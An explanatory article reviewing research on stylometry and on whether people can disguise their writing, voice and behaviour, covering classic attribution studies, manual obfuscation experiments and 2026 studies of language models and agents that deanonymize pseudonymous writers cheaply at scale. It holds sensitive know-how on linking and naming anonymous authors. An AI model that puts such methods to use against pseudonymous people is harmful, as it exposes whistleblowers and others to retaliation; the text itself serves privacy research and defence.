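# Can People Make Themselves Hard to Model by Disguising Their Writing, Voice and Behaviour?

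## What it means to model a person, and what a disguise is meant to prevent

Modelling a person means using the traces they leave, such as texts, recordings of speech, and records of typing or browsing, to build a system that can identify, link, profile, predict or imitate them. Obfuscation is meant to prevent this by changing a text, a recording or a pattern of behaviour so that it can no longer be traced to its source. The main tool for identifying writers is stylometry, which measures habits such as word frequencies and punctuation, usually to tell authors apart. Scholars first used it on disputed historical documents. Since about 2000, computer scientists have also studied it as a threat to online anonymity and looked for ways to defeat it.

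Suppose an employee posts an unsigned complaint about her company on a review site and hides her internet address. She has written under her own name for years, on a blog and a professional forum, and a conference has put a recording of one of her talks online.

Something close to this happened at Machine Zone, a mobile game company in Silicon Valley, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field. An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor wrote that nobody had verified the chief executive's announcement of a $250 million investment. The company sued the reviewer and tried to make Glassdoor hand over identifying records. Glassdoor refused, and an appeals court took its side. But Machine Zone would also have had its employees' emails, memos and reports, and it would not have needed a court order to read them.

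To illustrate what an employer could do with such files, the survey uses 17 authors from a research collection as a stand-in, each with about 6,500 words of known writing. One withheld sample represents the review. A simple program that counts common words ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for blind guessing. After offline software translated the sample into German and back, the true author fell to third place. The test used only one sample and a weak program, and an employer would still shortlist a suspect ranked third out of 17.

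### Five things others may want to do

The most obvious form of deanonymization is naming the author of the complaint, but linking two accounts also counts. For instance, somebody could show that whoever wrote the complaint also runs an old pseudonymous Reddit account, without learning who that person is. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested linking separately from naming. In one experiment, they split each user's Reddit history in two and measured how often a pipeline of language models could match the halves.

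Inferring traits is a more modest goal. The complaint may reveal the employee's age, first language or education. Each of these shortens the list of people who could have written it, even if none identifies her by itself. The survey cites an estimate, based on 2000 census data, that gender, birth date and post code together uniquely identify 63% of the US population.

Someone may instead want to predict her choices, such as whether she is about to resign or what salary she would accept. They may not need her name for this, just as a shop can forecast customer 4417's purchases without knowing who the customer is. Or someone may want to imitate her by generating text in her style or speech in her voice. The blog and the recorded talk are enough for that, so the complaint is irrelevant.

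A disguise aimed at one of these can leave the others unaffected. If the employee has an AI model paraphrase her complaint, that may hide her phrasing, but the facts in the complaint still point to people who knew them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found paraphrasing only a partial defence for this reason. Paraphrasing also does nothing to prevent imitation, since her signed posts and her talk are still online.

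A speaker can disguise a recording by transcribing it automatically and having a synthetic voice read out the transcript. This removes the speaker's timbre, pitch contour and the length of each sound. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) points out that anyone who still recognises the speaker must be doing so from what the speaker says. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) reports that vocabulary, syntax and function words can re-identify speakers from automatic transcripts, even those with errors. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) adds that these verbal cues become more informative as utterances accumulate. A synthetic voice may therefore protect someone who leaves a ten-second message far better than someone who gives an hour-long interview.

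### How stylometry works

People develop habits in how they choose between different ways of saying the same thing. In his post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which different people use in different proportions. One such ratio typically carries less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a few hundred of them together make a profile.

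The most useful markers tend to be function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Writers pay these words little attention, and their frequency depends little on the topic, unlike that of a word such as "war". Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, repeats an older rule that good markers should be frequent, easy to count and "relatively immune from conscious control". The last property makes a disguise hard to keep up by willpower.

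Programs also count punctuation and short sequences of characters, which capture word endings, spelling habits and spacing. In 2013, an analysis of the most common words and four-character sequences in a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith suggested that J. K. Rowling was the author, which she then confirmed.

The survey describes a controlled test from 2002 in which eight Dutch students with similar schooling each wrote nine pieces on set topics, three each of fiction, argument and description. Given two of the students to choose between, a program picked the right author more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that even people of similar background have individual writing habits, though choosing between two people is far easier than finding one among thousands.

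Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 77 *Federalist* essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788, and Hamilton and Madison both had claims to 12 of them. The method's founding success was to settle this question by counting, as Mosteller and Wallace (1963) describe in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, a summary of the book they published the next year. Sentence length did not help, because the two men averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Using 30 such words, calibrated on over 200,000 words of known writing, Mosteller and Wallace assigned all 12 essays to Madison, with odds of 80 to 1 in the weakest case. TIME's news report on the result, *Madison's Avenue*, raised the good objection that Hamilton might have written the essays and Madison, editing them, struck out every "upon".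 Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely, because Madison would have had to revise enormously to change all the other rates as well. A later study cited in the survey is less discouraging for people who want to hide their authorship. In 2006 Kacmarcik and Gamon found that changing 14 words per thousand was enough to reverse a standard method's attribution of the same essays. However, they altered the word counts directly and did not have to rewrite the sentences.

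The other landmark study, also dated now, stands out for its scale. Before 2012, most studies covered at most a few hundred authors. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) used 100,000 blogs. The researchers reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of upper-case words and the count of words that occur only once, and deliberately left out the topic. They then treated three posts from a blog as anonymous and had the program look for their source. It identified the right blog about 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 candidates about 35% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 12% when the program had to match one blog to a different blog by the same person. These figures no longer reflect the current risk, since Desai and colleagues report that a current model can name the writers of 55% of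 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from one text each, with no list of candidates.

Between those two dates, researchers largely stopped writing the list of features themselves. A learned author embedding comes from a neural network that turns each document into a string of numbers. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes how such a network trains. For a document i and another document j by the same author, training pushes down the quantity

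−log [ exp(rᵢ·rⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(rᵢ·rₖ / τ) ]

Here rᵢ is the string of numbers for document i, scaled to length one, k runs over the documents in the comparison, and τ sets how sharply the network must separate near neighbours. The product rᵢ·rⱼ is large when two documents get similar numbers, so the whole quantity is small only when a document lies closer to its author's other work than to everyone else's. A keyword search supplies documents by other authors with overlapping vocabulary, so the network cannot succeed on topic alone. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) counts LUAR, a 2021 model, among the first accurate embeddings of this kind, and lists several successors, one of which uses synthetic training texts to separate style from topic.

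A writer trying to disguise their style from a program that counts 30 words could in principle look up those words, but an embedding has no such list.

### Picking an author, or testing one

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text. In its classic form, a program ranks a list of candidates, so it puts someone first even if the true author is not on the list. If a former contractor wrote a complaint and the company tests only its 17 current staff, the top-ranked name will be someone who didn't write it. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the program answer "none of these" or abstain when its confidence is low.

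Authorship verification is the narrower task of determining whether two texts or two sets of texts have the same author. An investigator can test one suspect this way without knowing who else might have written the text.

To escape attribution from a short list, the employee only needs her text to resemble a colleague's known writing more than her own, and suspicion then falls on the colleague. Doing this on purpose is called "framing" in the survey. It isn't enough to escape verification, which requires her text to differ sufficiently from her own known writing, no matter who else's it resembles.

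### Counting hits, misses and false accusations

A single accuracy figure hides two quantities that matter to different people. Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly finds. Lermen and colleagues provide a convenient example. They gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 correctly, named 25 wrongly and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Its precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and its recall 226 out of 338, or 67%. (These users had all linked their LinkedIn pages publicly, so they were probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide.)

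Attackers can trade recall for precision by guessing only when they are confident. When Narayanan and colleagues let their program withhold uncertain guesses, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall only halved, to about 10%. Recall is roughly the employee's chance of exposure, while precision matters most to a colleague who might take the blame. A disguise that lowers average accuracy could still leave a minority of writers whom an attacker can name with near certainty, and the average alone would not show this.

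Both measures describe an attacker's record over many cases. For one text and one suspect, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if this person is the source than if someone else is. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate it with the word "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. On a standard model for rare events, the chance of that is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. The ratio is about 10 in Madison's favour. The rule for using it is

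final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who started undecided should now favour Madison by 10 to 1, while one who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, by about 100 to 1. If several words vary independently, their ratios multiply, which lets many weak clues combine into strong evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the complaint. Suppose the style evidence against the employee has a likelihood ratio of 10. If 17 people, including her, could equally well have written the complaint, her initial odds are 1 to 16, and the evidence raises the probability that she wrote it from 6% to about 38%. If 1,000 people could have written it, the same evidence raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Her safety therefore depends on the number of other plausible authors as well as on her prose. A rewrite that hides her style does little to protect her if it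 mentions a meeting with only six people in the room.

### What a disguise has to achieve

If nothing else mattered, a page of random words would be enough to defeat recognition. The organisers of PAN, a series of contests in which research teams run their programs on common tasks, therefore set three requirements. PAN's *Author Masking* defines a good disguise as safe (forensic analysis does not reveal the author), sound (the new text still follows from the meaning of the old one) and sensible (it does not attract notice). A program can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. Leaving a text unchanged is sound and sensible but not safe.

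PAN used four verification programs to check safety and had human reviewers judge the other two demands. So "safe" meant only that those four programs failed, and a different or newer one might succeed.

How much it matters that a disguise goes unnoticed depends on who is using it. A whistleblower may not mind if readers can tell that software has reworked the text, as long as they can't trace it to its author. The same discovery would defeat a literary forger's purpose. The employee is somewhere in between, because an obviously processed complaint may be less convincing and may prompt the company to hire a forensic linguist. The survey cites work from 2012 showing that machine translation leaves recognisable traces, so translating a text into another language and back risks revealing the disguise.

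The demands can also conflict. The Glassdoor reviewer wrote of "a total value 3 billion dollars", leaving out "of" after "value". A careful rewrite would add the word, because its omission is a clue to the writer's habits. But the rewrite would have to keep the figure, which is part of the complaint, even if so few people in the company knew the figure that it could help identify the writer.

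## Finding out how easily a writer can be identified

Before the employee picks a disguise for her complaint, she needs to know how easily someone could already identify her. That depends on who might look for her, what information they have, and how much she has published under her own name.

A writer's most obvious worry is her employer. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), expects that companies will soon be able to paste a former employee's detailed Glassdoor review into an AI model and learn who wrote it. Lermen and colleagues also worry about governments tracing dissidents, firms linking forum posts to customer profiles, and fraudsters choosing targets. Desai and colleagues add academics with a grudge against whoever rejected their paper.

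These people have very different evidence to work with. The academic has one review and a fair idea of who works in the field. A fraudster may have ten years of somebody's forum posts and no idea who that person is. The employer has the complaint, a staff list and a server full of emails. Two studies from 2026 cover much of this range. Desai and colleagues tested how well a writer can be identified from a single text alone. Lermen and colleagues tested how well an attacker can identify a writer from a whole posting history, with either the open web or a large database to search.

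### One text and nothing else

Desai and colleagues gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no candidate list and no samples of anyone's writing. The prompt asked for a list of clues with quotations, an argument about which clues mattered most, and then a name and a confidence between 0 and 1, even if the model was unsure. The models rarely refused.

The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers judge papers anonymously. One member of the team, Hal Daumé III, knew who had written each review because he had co-chaired the conference's programme. He had ethics approval for this experiment and ran it alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

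Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them (50% if variants such as an abbreviated first name are excluded). Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, reached 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and run, reached 5%.

Neither the reviews nor the link between reviews and reviewers had ever been public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. For texts from the public web, the researchers used only writing that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. That model cannot have been trained on them, yet it named the account behind 17% of Reddit comments and a co-author of 43% of new research papers, excluding papers that a detector classed as AI-written. This safeguard is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out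 after the researchers had collected the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such cutoffs generally cover only the first and largest phase of training, so later phases could have included some of the texts. Even so, the three strongest models did better on the private reviews than on the public Reddit comments and stories, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

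An attacker will often also have a list of suspects. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, and for 2,000 of the reviews the researchers added the 3,672 names for 2020 to the prompt. Fable 5.2's accuracy on these reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the public list. So when the true author was on the list, Fable 5.2 picked the right name about nine times in ten.

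People are much worse than language models at identifying the author of an anonymous paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested the case where a reviewer has a few hunches about who wrote the paper. Given the same suspects, all experts in closely related fields, human researchers picked the right author 11% of the time and language models 42%. A writer who judges how identifiable she is by whether her colleagues would recognise her prose will therefore underestimate the risk.

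Reddit users write under usernames, so there the model had to name the account. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 comments of at least 200 words from 32 of the site's forums, or subreddits. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of them, but the result depended heavily on how active the user had been in the same subreddit between June 2025 and May 2026:

| Posts and comments in the subreddit that year | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
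|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The overall figure of 31% therefore describes hardly anyone. It also gives more weight to heavy posters, who contributed more of the comments, and falls to 24% if every user counts equally. The rate varied by forum too. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a subreddit on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums to make their models better at coding.

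Someone who comments from a throwaway account risks having a model connect it to their main one. This test doesn't quite measure that risk, because the model had to name the account each comment came from, and the account's owner had no reason to write differently there.

### Familiarity, length and effort

The amount of a person's writing in a model's training data probably matters most, and post counts are a rough proxy for it. AI companies do not let outsiders inspect their training data, so Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They did this twice and averaged the two ratings. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3.

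The familiarity rating predicted success better than the other measures tested. If one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not are both picked at random, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher post count about 78% of the time. Among the ICML reviewers, the number of papers or citations a person had was almost useless as a predictor. How often their name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of web text was a somewhat better one. One model's ratings also predicted another model's successes, so the ratings seem to reflect how visible a person is online and not just a quirk of one model.

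It would take the employee a minute to ask a model about herself. A high rating would be bad news, but a low one is less reassuring than the averages suggest. Gemini 4 Argon named the right account for only 6% of the Reddit comments by users it rated below 1.5, but there were so many of these users that they accounted for 70 of its 126 correct identifications. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 6 out of 16 reviews for the *Nature* family of journals despite giving those writers low ratings. Stevens (2026), who calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, reports the same experience in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude said it didn't know who he was, yet it reliably identified him from his prose.

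Writers are easier to identify from longer texts. Among short stories and novel excerpts, Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 texts under 500 words and 13 of 30 texts over 4,000 words. A short text can be enough, however, if the model is familiar with the writer. According to Semafor, Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) recognised Piper every time from unpublished extracts of 150 words. The amount of text needed also varies with the kind of writing. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes tests by the columnist Megan McArdle, in which Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to name her. It needed fewer words of the eulogy she gave for her mother, even though she had removed the most specific biographical details.

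An attacker can also raise a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it works on a problem before answering. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, effort made almost no difference, with accuracy of 88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest. For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Only 19 accounts fell into that group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated unfamiliar, accuracy stayed at 0% until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The main results come from lower settings, so they understate how well a determined attacker could identify people with a modest online presence.

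### How far to trust a confident answer

Fable 5.2 correctly identified the writers of 27% of the public texts taken together, and an attacker could use its stated confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who ignored the rest would still have about four-fifths of the correct identifications.

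Claude models also tend to understate their confidence. Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17%, ten points below its accuracy, so the answers it gives with 30% confidence are probably right more than 30% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more.

Other models are less reliable. The same kind of confident mistake made up 3.3% of Argon's answers and 5.1% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 43%, but its accuracy was 5%. An amateur investigator who uses the cheapest model may get an answer that confidently names the wrong person.

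### A whole posting history

Lermen and colleagues gave their models much more information. Their web-searching agent, which identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, started from a summary of everything a user had posted. The researchers deleted details that would lead a search engine straight to the user, such as personal web pages, social media handles and code repositories, but kept employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web, compared candidates and named someone or gave no answer.

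Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues argue that this low cost matters more than any new skill, because a good investigator could use the same clues but might need hours per person. Most pseudonymous users were safe because nobody would spend that time on them.

The agent did less well on other groups. It named 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their software careers, with one wrong guess. Many of these users discussed their field in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts that Anthropic had published. The researchers had no list of the scientists' true names, so they judged these matches themselves. They rejected two other matches because details in the transcripts contradicted them.

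It is hard to tell how much of such a result comes from the language model and how much from the search engine, so the researchers built a more controlled system that searches a fixed database in four stages. In the main test, the attacker has a person's LinkedIn profile and tries to find that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The test had 987 targets, a separate group from the agent's 338.

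In the extract stage, a language model summarizes each person's posts in a short biography. In the search stage, another model turns every biography into a list of numbers, and the program picks the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to the target's. In the reason stage, a cheap model chooses the best match from those 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice. In the calibrate stage, the attacker sets a minimum confidence and discards every match below it.

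For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 attack that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Their version compared 332 fixed attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. With the threshold set so that 99% of guesses were right, it identified 0.1% of the targets. The extract and search stages alone identified 4.4%, and the full system 45.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from using a model to read and reason about the shortlisted biographies.

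A larger pool of accounts makes a writer only somewhat harder to identify. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of targets among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million, though this is a rough guess. They used models from late 2025, so a current attacker would probably do better.

The researchers caution that people who publicly link their accounts to LinkedIn are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, and they expect recall to be lower for people who are trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for other people, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them.

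That may be so, but precision would still fall, because the 90% figure depends on the targets as well as the agent. The agent made 25 wrong guesses among its 338 targets. If it made the same number among 338 more cautious people and named only 34 of them correctly, its precision would be 34 out of 59, or 58%.

### Who is exposed

A writer can run the one-text test on herself, as several people did when Opus 4.7 came out. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model identified her from unpublished drafts, from something she wrote in high school and from genres in which she had never published. Semafor journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

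A fair test requires unpublished text, and the model must have no information about whose account it is running on. Stevens cleared his custom instructions, changed his display name to "Unknown Visitor" and used an incognito chat. Such precautions are necessary because, in an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. They ran nearly all their later tests through a developer interface that doesn't pass on such details.

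If the model fails to name her, the result holds only for that model. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit accounts as Opus 5.5 had less than two months earlier, and the complaint will still be online when the next model is released. Deleting her blog now would not remove it from models already trained on it.

People who publish a lot for a wide readership are the easiest to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of those by writers with no profile there. Senior academics are also easier to identify than junior ones. Six researchers contributed private reviews to the study, and Opus 5.5 identified the author of 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior, but only 23% of those by the other four.

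Specific details also make a writer easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller film forums, using only the films each user discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and in general terms about a common subject is much harder to find.

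A writer's demographic group may also affect how easily models identify them. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had said various quotations, and 10 of the models were most accurate for speakers who were white, or for white men specifically. This fits the finding that models recognise the people who appear most in their training data. It does not show that white men are easier to identify from their writing style, because attributing a famous quotation tests memory.

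According to Semafor, Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Publishing nothing under a real name therefore protects well against the one-text test, but less well against a search of the kind Lermen and colleagues ran. Their system matched facts about jobs and schools, so a LinkedIn page was enough, even if its owner had published no prose. The employee has a blog, a professional forum and an employer with a staff list, so she should assume that she is easier to find than an average Reddit user.

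### Accusing the wrong person

Suppose the company has 10,000 current and former staff who could have written the complaint. An analyst compares it with one woman's emails and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. That sounds conclusive, but her initial odds were only 1 to 9,999, so the final odds are

1,000 : 9,999, or a probability of 1,000 / 10,999 ≈ 9%

If about one person in a thousand would match the complaint this well by chance, then around ten colleagues who didn't write it would match it too. She is one of about eleven people who fit, so the probability that she wrote it is about 9%. If other evidence showed that only 100 people knew about the events in the complaint, the same match would put that probability at 91%.

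Lermen and colleagues describe a related effect for an attacker who processes many accounts, some of whose owners are not in the database at all. If π is the share of targets who do have a match there,

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR]

TPR is recall, the share of matchable people whom the attacker finds. FMR is the share of matchable people for whom the attacker picks someone else, and FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Suppose an attacker has a recall of 50% and both error rates are 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the guesses are right. If one target in a hundred has a match, only 20% are right. An attacker can compensate by guessing less often. One version of the Lermen system could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. An angry manager with one complaint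 and one suspect may not have the discipline to hold back a guess.

A candidate list can also force errors. In the ICML test, the prompt told Fable 5.2 that the author had to be on the list, but this was false for 16% of the reviews, so any name it gave for them was wrong. Those reviews account for about two-thirds of its mistakes with the list.

Asking a model the same question again does not settle whether its answer is right. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 94 of those answers were wrong. Agreement between runs is some evidence that an answer is right, but five runs of one model are far from independent.

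Some people are more likely than others to be falsely accused of writing a text. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, counted how often models ranked each author near the top for texts that the author had not written. They tested five models on two collections of texts, and every model made this mistake far more often for some authors than for others. The models represent each author as a point in space, and the authors most at risk were those near the centre, whose writing the models place close to the group's average. A colleague with unremarkable prose may therefore be more likely than most to be blamed for a complaint she didn't write.

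## Changing one's writing style by hand

A person can disguise a text without software, either by avoiding her own writing habits or by imitating another author. Researchers usually call the first method obfuscation, although the word also covers disguise by software. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* points out that a whistleblower can use either method even if her employer monitors every computer she has.

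### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt's experiment in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012). They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 45 who followed the instructions. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words.

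In the first piece, the writers described their neighbourhood and tried to hide their identity, without any advice on how to do so. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in his style and in the third person. The whole task took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

Three programs then tried to pick each author from among 5 to 40 candidates. The strongest used 557 measurements, 403 of them frequencies of function words. It was right about 82% of the time on the writers' earlier work, even with 40 candidates. On the obfuscated essays, the two weaker programs did no better than chance and the strongest did only slightly better. The imitations were at least as hard to trace. With McCarthy himself among the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though the strongest program did so only about half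 as often as the others.

Early results suggested that better programs would more often identify authors who had disguised their style. In *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, Juola and Vescovi ran a large set of attribution methods on essays from a 12-person pilot of the same experiment, and many of the more robust methods still worked. According to the survey, the most informative measurement in their tests was the frequency of three-character sequences, which the pilot's own programs had not used.

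### What a control group changed

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first reran the strongest program on the original essays, adjusting its counts for text length and putting all the measurements on a common scale. The survey, which describes an earlier version of this work, reports that the program then identified the right author of about 35% of the obfuscated essays with 5 candidates and about 15% with 40. Guessing would give 20% and 2.5%. So some of the protection seen in the original experiment came from how the attacker had processed the measurements.

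They then repeated the experiment with new writers and a better design. In 2012, everyone had written both pieces, on different topics, and nobody had written an undisguised piece for comparison. This time every participant wrote one essay about their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to write normally, 27 to obfuscate and 17 to imitate McCarthy. The strongest program's accuracy was as follows:

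| Candidates | Guessing | Undisguised | Obfuscation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 48.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 36.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 7.4% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 30.2% | 4.3% | too few writers |

The undisguised column is surprising because, when choosing among ten candidates, the program failed to identify nearly two-thirds of the people who made no attempt to hide.

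The reason is how Brennan and colleagues measured accuracy without a disguise. They cut each person's earlier writing into passages of about 500 words, trained the program on some and tested it on the others. The typical writer had submitted five documents, which made about 13 passages, so a test passage often came from the same document as a training passage. The program could therefore match subject matter as well as style. Subject matter no longer helped with the neighbourhood essays, but in their 2012 comparison Brennan and colleagues counted the whole drop in accuracy as an effect of the disguise.

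As a rough calculation, suppose that the program would also have scored at least 82% on the new writers' earlier work. Measured from 82%, the 14.0% for obfuscation with ten candidates is a fall of 68 points. Accuracy on undisguised essays was only 36.6%, so the new topic and the different kind of writing account for about 45 of those points, and the disguise accounts for the other 23.

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the 23 points that obfuscation removed were still most of the program's remaining advantage over guessing. The first study overstated the effect, but it correctly found that untrained people can make themselves much harder for this kind of program to identify.

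It is less clear which method is better, because imitation did better in 2012 and obfuscation did better in the replication. Wang and colleagues suggest that people differ in their skill at disguise, and that McCarthy's style may suit a third-person account of one's day better than a description of one's neighbourhood. The groups were also so small that a few different volunteers could have reversed the order. With ten candidates, the percentages amount to about 8 of the 21 undisguised essays, 4 of the 27 obfuscated ones and 4 of the 17 imitations. All the differences from the control group passed the researchers' significance tests, but those tests compared 1,000 overlapping sets of candidates drawn from the same few people, so they are a poor guide to how much the results would vary with new participants.

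The employee may be worse off than the control group, because her complaint and the emails and reports on the company's server are all about the company. An attacker who compares them can use much of the overlap in subject matter that the neighbourhood essays removed.

### Stronger attackers

Wang and colleagues published their results in August 2026, but they collected the essays between March and June 2019 and tested them against old methods. Besides the program from 2012, they used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and a simple program that counts 512 function words. None of these experiments tested a current language model on text disguised by hand. Such a model can also use what an essay says about a neighbourhood, which a count of function words ignores. Kelsey Piper's experience is also a bad sign, since Claude recognised her in genres in which she had never published.

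The amount of known writing available for each candidate also matters. The replication gave the program 7,000 to 8,000 words per candidate. In a 2014 study described in the survey, Almishari and colleagues had about 14,750 words from each Yelp reviewer and paid other people to rewrite some of the reviews. This should disguise the writer better than rewriting one's own text, because it brings in somebody else's habits. Accuracy among 40 candidates fell from 95% to 55%, still far above chance. The rewriters had mostly changed individual sentences and kept the structure of the review. The method also requires the writer to show her text to a stranger.

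According to the survey, nobody had tested manual disguise against authorship verification as of 2023. This is the test an employer with a single suspect would run.

### Habits people change and habits they miss

People who try to hide their style tend to simplify it. Several of the 2012 participants told Brennan and colleagues that they had been "dumbing down" their writing, and measurements confirmed that their sentences and words were shorter and their texts easier to read. Some writers disguised their style badly. Others had a style that often led the programs to attribute other people's disguised essays to them.

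When people disguise their style in short messages, they change the features that are easy to see. De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen (2023), in *Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages*, asked 120 Dutch students to imagine that a friend had died in suspicious circumstances while staying with them. The students had to send messages from the friend's phone as though she were still alive. Some only had to disguise their own style, while others received pages of her real conversations to imitate. When asked about their methods, the students mostly mentioned emojis, punctuation, greetings and sign-offs.

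Students asked only to disguise their writing produced messages that did not differ significantly from their normal ones in average length, sentence length, punctuation or number of emojis. Individual students may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in a group average. Students who imitated the friend changed much more. Between 95% and 98% of their messages contained an emoji, compared with 53% to 64% of normal messages, and all but four students used one of the friend's own greetings. One of those four instead copied the friend's mother, opening with her pet name for the friend.

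De Boer and colleagues conclude that people notice their own habits more easily when they can compare them with someone else's. This is a good reason to have a model text at hand, although the messages averaged only 30 to 40 words and much of what the students copied was a greeting and an emoji.

Deeper language habits are harder to fake. Grant and MacLeod, whose work de Boer and colleagues review, found that police officers posing as children online could imitate vocabulary, spelling and punctuation fairly well but had more trouble with pragmatics, meaning how a person uses messages to do things such as ask a favour or change the subject. The linguist Dern found that native speakers who pretend to be foreigners give themselves away by using idioms correctly.

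People who disguise their writing also change some of their function words, but apparently not enough. The survey reports that the simple program that counts 512 of these words beat chance on disguised essays from both the original experiment and the replication. Telling people what to change doesn't fully solve the problem. Users of Anonymouth, a program that advises writers on which features to alter, struggled to follow its suggestions when it tracked a large set of features, so its developers cut the set to nine.

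### Whether the disguise shows

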